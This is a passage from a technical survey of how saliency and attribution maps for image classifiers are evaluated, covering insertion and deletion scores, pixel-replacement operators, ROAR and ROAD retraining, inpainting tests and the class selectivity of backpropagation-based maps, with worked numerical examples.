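Some recent work builds the same connection into its definition of attribution. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that find and label objects in a photograph. It defines the goal as finding the order of regions that maximises the area under the insertion curve, and insertion is also the first faithfulness score in its results. It starts from an existing greedy search, which tries every remaining region at each step and adds the one that most improves a closely related score. On COCO photographs divided into 100 regions, the greedy search has an insertion score of 0.546. The paper's faster search,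 PhaseWin, gets 0.514, a method based on random masks gets 0.441, and Grad-CAM gets 0.244.

The lead over Grad-CAM comes mainly from searching for a high insertion score. Comparing PhaseWin with the greedy search is more informative, because both optimise the same objective. PhaseWin reaches between 90 and 99 per cent of the greedy search's insertion score, depending on the dataset and number of regions, with roughly a fifth to a third as many model runs.

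Optimising a score is legitimate if the score defines what the user wants to know. Someone who asks for the smallest region whose blurring removes the label "truck" should prefer the method that finds it. But a researcher who takes a good score as evidence of something broader, such as what the classifier relies on in ordinary photographs, may be misled, because the optimiser may have found a region that works only for that network's response to that particular edit. Scoring a map on the edit used to make it resembles testing a classifier on its own training images, and the natural remedy is similarly to test the map on edits that played no part in making it.

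Fong and Vedaldi ran a test of this kind on 5,000 ImageNet images. They blurred each learned mask further and thresholded it at values from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so that every pixel was either fully kept or fully removed. This destroyed any fine pattern of partly removed pixels that the optimiser might have exploited. They then removed the resulting regions using a constant colour, random noise or blur. GoogLeNet's normalised probability fell quickly as the threshold rose with all three methods, although the masks had been learned with blur alone.

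This is good evidence that the masks don't just exploit a peculiarity of blurring. It only partly addresses the charge of circularity, because the experiment included no other method's maps and no random regions of the same size. Raising the threshold also enlarges the removed region, and removing enough of any photograph will destroy the prediction. A stronger test would remove the same area for every method, with an operator that was not used to optimise any of the maps.

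### Maps that support the wrong label

Even with a new removal operator, a test measures only whether a map supports the label that the classifier chose. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the same method is used to support a different label. They took a small photograph of a bird that a network had labelled "bird" with a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" with at most 0.00001, and optimised a mask for "frog". They then restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by this mask, with grey everywhere else. The probability of "frog" rose enough to give an area under the insertion curve of 0.71.

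A high insertion score therefore doesn't establish that the kept pixels caused the original prediction. The network can respond to the shape of the grey area, so a mask may partly create the outline of a frog instead of revealing a frog in the image. If a method can produce a convincing map for a label to which the network gives a very low probability, its convincing map for "bird" is weaker evidence of what the network relies on.

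Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let f be the network's probability for a label on the full photograph, and let g be the insertion score of the map that the method makes for this label. Then

completeness = min(g/f, 1)

soundness = min(f/g, 1)

Completeness is low if the map supports the label less strongly than the full photograph does, and soundness is low if it supports the label more strongly. The full definitions replace very small values with a minimum (0.01 for completeness and 0.001 for soundness). A method's score on an image is its worst result over all labels, and the final score is the average over images. For the frog mask, soundness is 0.001/0.71, or about 0.001.

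A photograph of a desk shows why completeness and soundness are both useful. The network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Lightly smoothed masks, one for each label, give insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness is 1 for both labels, but soundness for "desktop computer" is only 0.13/0.29, or about 0.45. More heavily smoothed masks give insertion scores of 0.65 and 0.15. Completeness for "desk" drops to 0.97, while soundness for "desktop computer" rises to almost 0.9. On ordinary insertion for the top label, the lightly smoothed mask scores higher.

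The pattern was similar on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues ran their own method with masks learned at full resolution and with masks enlarged from a coarser grid. The full-resolution masks scored slightly higher on insertion (0.77 against 0.74) and completeness (0.86 against 0.84), but much lower on soundness (0.58 against 0.84). The difference in soundness is a reason to smooth maps that doesn't depend on how they look to people.

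A method can also score well on soundness without looking for evidence for each label, by computing a mask for the top label and returning it for every other label. For example, a mask that reveals a bird gives little support to "frog". Gupta and colleagues found that one existing method did this, and that their own method's soundness rose sharply when they made it do the same. They suggest also checking completeness for labels that the network considers possible but doesn't choose.

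Their baselines raise a more basic doubt about the older scores. On Imagenette, a random map had a deletion score of 0.45, better than the 0.48 of Dabkowski and Gal's masking network and the 0.58 of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask, even though Fong and Vedaldi had designed it for deletion. Gupta and colleagues conclude that deletion provides little signal on these datasets. A smooth blob at the centre of the image did badly on deletion (0.66), but its crop score of −0.97 beat that of every earlier method they tested, and its insertion score of 0.74 nearly matched the best earlier one.

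The random map's success fits Fong's warning that deletion tests can favour scattered pixels. The random map's highest-ranked pixels are spread over the photograph, so greying them adds specks that disturb the texture of the whole image. The learned mask's pixels form one patch, so greying them leaves the rest of the photograph intact. If this explanation is right, the random map lowered the score by damaging the whole image, without identifying the evidence for the class.

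## What replaces the deleted pixels

An image classifier takes a fixed grid of numbers, so nobody can take a pixel out of a photograph and leave nothing behind. A tester who "deletes" a region has to put other values in its place. If the target score then falls, there are three possible reasons:

- The photograph has lost evidence for the class.
- The replacement has added evidence for another class.
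- The edited image is unlike any in the training data, so nothing in training determined how the network should respond to it.

A deletion test measures reliance only if the first reason accounts for most of the fall. That was probably not the case in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, where a random map scored better than two learned masks.

### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi use three removal operators. With their mask m (1 keeps a pixel and 0 deletes it), the new value of pixel u is one of the following:

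- constant: m(u)x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))μ₀
- noise: m(u)x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))η(u)
- blur: Σ_v g_s(v − u)x₀(v), with s = σ₀(1 − m(u))

Here μ₀ is an average colour and η(u) is a separate random value for each pixel. The Gaussian kernel g_s replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and its width s reaches σ₀ = 10 pixels where the mask is 0. The paper prints the width as σ₀m(u), which would blur the kept pixels and leave the deleted ones sharp, so the intended factor must be 1 − m(u).

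Dabkowski and Gal write the edited image more generally as

E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and A is any alternative image. They point out that every choice of A introduces evidence of its own. Filling a region with green may suggest grass, for example, and so raise the probability of "giraffe" and other classes that often appear with grass.

Blur adds less evidence but also removes less, because it erases fine detail and leaves large, smooth shapes intact. Dabkowski and Gal warn that it therefore works poorly on scenes such as a seashore or mountains. If the score for "seashore" stays high after blurring, the network may still be responding to the blurred seashore.

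### Masks that exploit the replacement

Methods that learn a mask are especially prone to artefacts, because the optimiser will use any edit that lowers the score. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask produced structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used only a constant colour, it added sharp artefacts to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. Constant colour and noise cause this more readily than blur because they allow sharp contrasts. Dabkowski and Gal show a more extreme case, in which a mask with a barely visible effect stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat. Such a mask gives almost no information about which parts of the cat the classifier uses.

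Fong and Vedaldi add three safeguards to their deletion objective, which becomes

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average over τ of f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); m))

The first safeguard is jitter, in the last term, which averages the class probability over small random shifts of the image relative to the mask, so a pattern that works at only one exact alignment loses its effect. The second is the middle term, a total-variation penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. With β = 3, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change in four steps of 0.25 adds only 0.0625. The third is to learn the mask at low resolution and enlarge it. For GoogLeNet, the optimiser adjusts 784 values (28 by 28) instead of 50,176 (224 by 224). The settings printed for the sky example already include the default total-variation penalty, so this penalty alone may not be enough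 when a constant colour replaces the deleted pixels.

Dabkowski and Gal also randomise the replacement while training their masking network, using a blurred copy of the photograph half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise. This prevents the network from relying on one particular fill, and they report that it greatly improves the masks.

These safeguards restrict which masks a method can learn. They don't help with scoring a finished gradient map, because the test has to delete whichever pixels the map ranks highest, however scattered they are. Other researchers have therefore tried changing the network or the replacement pixels.

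### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Repeat for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of pixels.
3. For each percentage, train a new network from scratch on the edited training photographs.
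4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test photographs.

The new network was trained on images containing constant-coloured pixels, so these pixels no longer make the test images unusual. If a map is good, deleting the pixels it marks as important causes a large fall in accuracy.

The case for retraining is clearest when the removed pixels are random. A ResNet-50 network classified ordinary ImageNet photographs with 76.68 per cent accuracy. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the label, and the original network failed largely because the input was unfamiliar.

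In ROAR tests on three large datasets, gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random maps, and SmoothGrad was no improvement. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random maps. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps.

The main objection to ROAR is that retraining produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to explain why a network chose one class over another, treats ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features.

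In the polar bear example, if ROAR replaces the snow that a snow detector's faithful maps mark, the new network can learn to recognise the bears instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful maps get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect this way. They suggest measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since it should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

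Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example also raises doubts. It has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They remove the other twelve first, which is the order the worst possible map would give. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, which makes this map look good. With retraining, accuracy doesn't fall until they start removing the informative features. However, their formula adds the same random disturbance to all 16 features in different proportions. A linear model can use the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore probably did depend on the twelve, in which case the fall without retraining correctly reflected what that model relied on.

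Another limitation is that ROAR requires a lot of training. Hooker and colleagues created 540 edited datasets and trained five networks on each. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper on a new attribution method, ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, because of the amount of computation involved.

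### Information in the shape of the removed region

Retraining also allows the new network to learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the tester covers the object with a constant colour. The retrained network can then infer the label from the position of the covered area. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

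They separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the edited image. The mutual information I(x′; C) measures how much the edited image reveals about the class, and it satisfies

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the image provides beyond the mask, which the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the edited image, and it is zero if the mask is visible in the image. In the left-or-right example with equally common labels, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the edited image gives the whole label even though the object is gone.

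The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from one version of SmoothGrad, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the mask harder to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

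To test the fill's effect, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With retraining, the correlation was −0.01 for a constant colour and 0.61 for ROAD's fill. ROAD's fill also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore omits retraining, and scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

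ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the deleted area's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo smoothed finished attribution maps without using the network or the photograph. Although this can't add information about the network, Gaussian smoothing improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

This doesn't prove that the smoothed maps were worse, since smoothing can bring a noisy measurement closer to the truth without adding information. Random regions give clearer evidence because they have no connection with the network. Song and colleagues removed half of each CUB bird photograph and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0 per cent when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28.2 per cent when they formed one solid, randomly chosen rectangle. ROAR would rank the rectangle far above the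 scattered pixels, although neither is an explanation. Ordinary deletion appears to have the opposite bias, towards scattered pixels. With retraining, a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps from their surroundings but can't recover a large missing area. This may also be why the two successful variants of SmoothGrad did so well under ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects.

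Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation alongside the scores, so that readers can see whether a method scores better because its maps are smooth. They don't ask researchers to abandon either test.

Papers in 2026 still use ROAD, usually as a second check. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD because the shape of the removed pixels can leak information in ordinary insertion and deletion tests. The paper's own method had the best combined score across both removal orders on all three ImageNet classifiers, in agreement with its other measures. Trędowicz and colleagues first replace pixels with the mean colour, starting with the least relevant, and then use ROAD in both orders. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), on classifiers of extremely large images, still reports ordinary deletion but warns that the score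 can depend on the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

A tester could train the network to handle missing input from the start, which would avoid ROAR's switch to a retrained one. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried this with text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Text poses the same problem because testers usually hide a word by replacing it with a special token that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data.

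Hase and colleagues also question the usual argument for retraining. Hooker and colleagues ask whether a fall in accuracy comes from lost information or from unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, the cause of a fall in confidence is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the model's prediction changed. Their own objection is that users expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data. The model's response to unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights and its designers' choices, so these influence the scores too.

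One training method adds a copy of every text in a batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Training on incomplete texts also changed explanation scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a random search for important words lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points on average, compared with 31.6 points for the model trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar input, which can easily push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. But part of the gap may be a real difference between the models, because training on incomplete texts also encourages a model to use whatever evidence remains.

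Unlike ROAR, this approach can test an explanation of a single prediction by the model that made it. But developers have to train the model this way before anyone explains it. If a classifier is already in use, the approach produces a second model, and results from that model may not apply to the original. The experiments also covered only text, so they don't show how well the method works on photographs.

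### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, apply a similar idea to images. They divide a photograph into equal patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the target logit drops. They add up the attribution values within each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the logit drops. With four patches, a map that ranks them all correctly scores 1, and a map that swaps only the top two scores 0.8.

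Before the test, the network is fine-tuned on photographs, half of which have one random patch replaced by a constant, so that it becomes familiar with images missing a patch. Because the patch's position is independent of the class C, the mask M carries no information about the class, so I(C; M) = 0. All attribution methods are tested on the same fine-tuned network, whereas ROAR trains different networks for each method.

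Before fine-tuning, deleting the most damaging patch from each photograph lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.12 to 41.94 per cent, a loss of 34 points. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 76.92 to 53.97 per cent, a loss of 23 points. About a third of the original loss was apparently due to unfamiliarity with the missing patch, although it covered only a small part of the image.

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. Networks designed to be explainable had significantly better maps than standard ones. Maps that kept the sign of each attribution often did better than maps of absolute values, which contradicts earlier findings. The researchers could also compare maps from different networks, because changes in a network's confidence don't affect the ranking of its patches.

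The protocol also has drawbacks. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about seven hours and could change what the network relies on. Hesse and colleagues found little effect on the network's accuracy or learned features, but classifiers with similar accuracy can still rely on different things, as the polar bear classifiers showed. The test also doesn't show which pixels matter within a patch.

Redundancy is probably the largest problem. If either of two seals is enough for the label and each lies in its own patch, deleting one patch may hardly lower the logit. A map that correctly marks both seals can then score badly. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Their protocol therefore reliably measures the effect of single deletions, whereas the smallest region whose deletion destroys the classification depends on deleting several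 parts together.

### Painting in a plausible replacement

A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, which is called inpainting. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) do this with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They show that deleting randomly chosen pixels, blurring them or replacing them with the mean colour can change a network's prediction even when most of the picture is still visible. Some of the new labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle", had nothing to do with the photograph.

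One test repaints the highest-ranked patches to resemble the classifier's second choice. If the classifier ranks "cat" first and "dog" second for a photograph, the program repaints the top 10 to 50 per cent of patches using the prompt "dog". The map scores zero unless the prediction changes to "dog". If it does change, the tester computes a second map, for "dog" on the new image. The score is the share of the second map's top patches that were either repainted or already important for "dog" in the original image.

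SmoothGrad ranked first for the convolutional networks with the older operators, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, did better with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had scored well because deleting its scattered pixels made the image unnatural. That fits the bias towards scattered damage. But inpainting may favour coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, because Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels badly and the test therefore groups each map into patches.

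The scoring rule also favours some maps regardless of the network. If a random baseline draws a new map each time, its top 10 per cent of patches will overlap the permitted area by only about 19 per cent, even when the prediction changes as required. A method that marks similar places every time will overlap it much more. The rule may therefore account for part of the clear separation from random maps that Cohen and colleagues report.

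A more basic difficulty is that inpainting adds new evidence by design. The prediction may change because the new region contains a convincing dog, whether or not the old region contained what the classifier used to recognise the cat. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 per cent because Stable Diffusion often fills larger gaps by simply adding another object. They also have to exclude photographs whose second class it can't draw. Their user study found that the ranking matched human preferences better than older tests did, but that is evidence that the maps look plausible to people, not that they show what the classifier relies on.

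Inpainting is unsuitable for testing some classifiers. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. It rules out filling regions with a diffusion model because the fill would contain the traces that these classifiers are meant to detect.

### Conclusions that hold across operators

Rankings of similar attribution methods are among the least stable results. The table compares plain integrated gradients with its SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad versions. All four tests used retraining.

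| Test | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Constant colour, most relevant first, three large datasets (Hooker and colleagues) | Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, plain, SmoothGrad |
| Constant colour, most relevant first, CIFAR-10 (Rong and colleagues) | Plain, VarGrad, squared SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad |
| Constant colour, least relevant first, CIFAR-10 (Rong and colleagues) | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
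| ROAD's fill, either order, CIFAR-10 (Rong and colleagues) | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad comes last in the first two rows and first in the others. The first row uses a different dataset, but the other three share one, so changing the removal order and the fill is enough to reverse the result. Anyone claiming that one of these methods is more faithful than another needs to specify both. The finding that gradient maps are worse than random also depends on the use of ROAR, in which the shape of the removed region has a large effect and a new network can use evidence that the original ignored.

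Conclusions about a particular region can be more robust. In Fong and Vedaldi's 5,000-image test, for example, the score fell with all three operators, which a side effect of one fill is unlikely to explain. But all three operators could share an effect caused by the shape of the deleted region. A tester can check for this by deleting a region of the same shape elsewhere in the photograph. If deleting the original region lowers the score much more under every operator, the content of that region is the most likely reason.

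By this standard, the evidence about the spoon and the truck's bumper is incomplete, because Fong and Vedaldi report those checks with blur only. The comparison with the jar is some evidence that general damage to the image doesn't explain the spoon result. The bumper result is also hard to attribute to general damage, which would more likely lower the probability of "truck" than raise it. But the blurred patch may itself have looked more like part of a truck, and repeating the test with noise or a constant colour would help rule that out.

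## Selectivity to output neurons

Every deletion test must replace the deleted pixels with something, and the result can depend on the replacement. A selectivity test avoids this problem by leaving the image unchanged. It measures how much the attribution map changes when the tester chooses a different output neuron.

The attribution maps for two output neurons should differ wherever the neurons rely on different evidence. For example, a photograph might show a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and a network's "dog" logit might depend only on the left half and its "cat" logit only on the right. A method that returns the same map for both logits must then be wrong about at least one of them. If both neurons relied on the same pixels, the same map could be right for both.

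### Replacing the neuron

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested whether three backward methods depend on the neuron from which the signal starts. They write the backward pass as a function of two inputs:

map = φ†(e, r)

The selector e is a vector with one entry per neuron, usually 1 for the neuron to explain and 0 for the others. The other input, r, is information the network stores during the forward pass. Each ReLU stores a mask showing which of its inputs were positive. Each max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, stores "switches" showing where each of those values was. Convolutions are linear, so they don't need to store anything.

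The three methods are the gradient, the DeConvNet and a hybrid called DeSaliNet, which follows the guided backpropagation rule. They differ in how they handle ReLUs, and the DeConvNet ignores the stored masks there.

Both e and r can carry information about the neuron. Zeiler and Fergus made their DeConvNet pictures from images they chose for strongly exciting a neuron. The masks and switches for such an image already reflect the pattern the neuron responds to. The picture could therefore seem specific to the neuron even if the backward pass ignored e.

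To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi fixed r at the values that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, stored for a photograph of a house. They tried three selectors: the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, and a random mixture of all the neurons with no negative weights. The choice of selector barely changed the maps from any of the three methods, especially when the signal started from the final layer of class scores (before the softmax). They conclude that the maps depend mainly on r and are a poor guide to individual neurons.

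The mixture is particularly informative for the gradient because, when r is fixed, the gradient's backward pass is linear in e. The map for a mixture of neurons is therefore the same mixture of their separate maps. If the separate maps had marked different places, the mixture's map should have spread over all of them, but it looked much like the map for one neuron.

This evidence is visual. The paper prints the maps for the house and refers to further examples in a supplement. Readers can see the same house in every map, but the paper doesn't report a similarity score, so they can't tell how much the finer pattern changed.

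Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much of the photograph r contains. They trained networks to reconstruct an image from another network's output and different parts of r. With both masks and switches, the error was 15 per cent lower than with switches alone and 46 per cent lower than with masks alone. Masks and switches record where features occurred but not how strong they were. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. If one keeps the phase and randomises the strength of each wave, the edges are still recognisable.

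### Good segmentation without selectivity

Maps that hardly depend on the chosen neuron can still find objects. For each of 4,276 ImageNet photographs, Mahendran and Vedaldi computed a map for the most active class neuron. They gave each map to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough map into an outline of the foreground, and compared the result with an annotated outline. Scores are percentages.

| Starting map | Mean IoU, AlexNet | Pixel accuracy, AlexNet | Mean IoU, VGG-16 | Pixel accuracy, VGG-16 |
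|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 82.82 | 56.33 | 82.45 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 82.31 | 56.25 | 83.29 |
| DeConvNet | 48.26 | 75.85 | 48.16 | 76.52 |

A fixed Gaussian blob, which uses no network, had a mean IoU of 46.27 and a pixel accuracy of 78.97. The gradient map's IoU was almost 11 points higher, close to the 57.3 of an earlier system by Guillaumin and colleagues that used annotated boxes for 60,000 training images.

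Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that gradient and DeSaliNet maps emphasise whatever foreground object the network has detected, whichever neuron the tester selects. The segmentation test can't reveal this because it uses only one map per photograph. Only 215 of the dataset's 445 categories overlap with the classes in the networks' training data. The networks had no neuron for the other 230, so the maps for those photographs had to be based on a different class.

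The DeConvNet was equally unselective but segmented much less well, probably because it doesn't use the ReLU masks. GrabCut also contributed to the segmentation scores. A similar blob scored only 24.0 in the earlier study, and Mahendran and Vedaldi note that GrabCut greatly improves even a weak starting map.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offer a mathematical reason for the lack of selectivity. They start with a small network that has one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by random connections to the classes. Let y be a patch of the image, w_i a filter and V_ik the weight that connects this filter's response at the patch to class k. The signal that returns to the patch is

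Σ h(V_ik) w_i, summed over the filters with w_i·y > 0

For the gradient, h leaves each weight unchanged. For guided backpropagation, it sets negative weights to zero.

A patch of two pixels, y = (1, 0), activates only the first two of the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The gradient is the weighted sum of those two filters. If both have a weight of 1 for the chosen class, the gradient is (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. If the weights are 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the patch. In that second case, guided backpropagation drops the negative weight and returns (1, 1).

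With hundreds of filters, the irregularities average out. Guided backpropagation sums many filters that respond to the patch, all with positive weights, so the result approaches a multiple of the patch whichever class the tester chose. In the gradient, positive and negative weights cancel on average, leaving noise that depends on the class. Nie and colleagues prove both results for a sufficiently large number of filters. They estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

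In this small network, the DeConvNet also produces noise, but it reconstructs the image once max pooling is added. The pooling switches then provide much of the information that the missing ReLU masks would have provided.

Training complicates the argument because the weights are no longer random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, but do so in the same way for every class. As part of their evidence, they show that the weights feeding two neurons in VGG's first fully connected layer have nearly identical histograms. This evidence is weaker than the proof, because two neurons can have the same histogram of weights and still be connected to different features.

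Their experiments give more direct support. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and DeConvNet maps stayed almost the same. In another experiment, they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones. The guided backpropagation map again hardly changed.

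### Convergence to a single direction

A different argument applies to methods that pass back only positive contributions, including excitation backpropagation and a common version of LRP. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write each layer's backward step as a matrix with no negative entries. The backward pass multiplies these matrices, and each column of the product is the map for one neuron. They prove that, under mild conditions, the columns of a long enough product all point in the same direction. Choosing a different neuron then changes only the map's scale, and normalising the map for display removes that difference.

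In an example network, each layer has two neurons and every step uses the same matrix A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Cosine similarity measures how closely two columns align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Layers | Map for neuron A | Map for neuron B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 40/41 = 0.976 |
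| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 364/365 = 0.997 |

After three layers, the two maps, each rescaled to a maximum of 1, are (1, 0.93) and (0.93, 1), which would look almost identical as heatmaps. The maps converge because each new column is a sum of the previous columns with no subtraction, so it has to lie between them.

Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. If the rows are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the two columns stay at right angles through any number of layers. But with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the cosine similarities after one, two and three layers are −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997. The columns end up pointing in nearly opposite directions, so a map of absolute values would be nearly the same for both neurons. Sixt and colleagues found that versions of LRP with a negative part can converge too.

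To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent two random vectors back from an upper layer and computed the cosine similarity of the signals at each layer below. They used 200 images and five random vectors for each. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every altered backward rule except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When they blocked this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well, which supports their explanation.

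They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Convolutions slow the convergence because distant parts of the image don't mix immediately. A map can therefore keep coarse information about where the evidence for a class is, even after its finer detail has become the same for every class. This may be why excitation backpropagation did better than the gradient in the pointing game. Its developers also take maps from intermediate layers, so the signal passes through fewer matrices.

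Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because images in common datasets usually show one kind of object. They add that the problem may not matter in some applications. For example, a map that ignores the later layers could still be useful for a brain scan in which simple local features predict Alzheimer's disease and nothing supports a competing diagnosis.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a more favourable view, arguing that maps from altered backward rules show the input information used in a decision, without scoring each input's importance. It also points out that such maps have helped to find spurious correlations, and that the earlier theories explain known behaviour without predicting anything new. On this view, a map that marks both the dog and the cat could correctly show what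 the network processed, but it still wouldn't show which animal supported the "dog" logit.

### A masking network that ignored the class

Methods without a backward pass can also lack selectivity. The masking network of Dabkowski and Gal takes a photograph and a class as input. When they always supplied the correct class during training, the network learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object.

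They solved this by supplying a false class 30 per cent of the time. In these cases the loss consisted only of the penalty on the mask's area, so the best response was an empty mask. The network could no longer do well on both true and false classes without using the class input.

Training on false labels makes the masks selective, but the selectivity comes partly from the labels rather than the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a desk a probability of 0.13 for "desktop computer". If training uses "desktop computer" as the false class, the masking network learns to return an empty mask, even if something in the picture raised that probability. This training also doesn't directly teach the network to separate two classes that are both present.

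### Measuring the change

A simple measure compares the maps for two very different classes. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) uses the classes with the highest and lowest scores on a photograph:

CS = sim(map for c_max, map for c_min)

Here sim is a measure of similarity, such as Pearson correlation, so lower values mean greater selectivity. The test uses these classes because they seldom depend on the same features.

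The result can depend on the similarity measure. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and averaged the Euclidean distance between them. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the DeConvNet, so they call the gradient class-sensitive. They cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as an earlier observation of the same thing, but that paper reported that gradient maps barely changed.

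The two results may be compatible. Take these gradient maps of four pixels:

- neuron A: (1, −1, 0, 0)
- neuron B: (−1, 1, 0, 0)
- neuron C: (0, 0, 1, −1)

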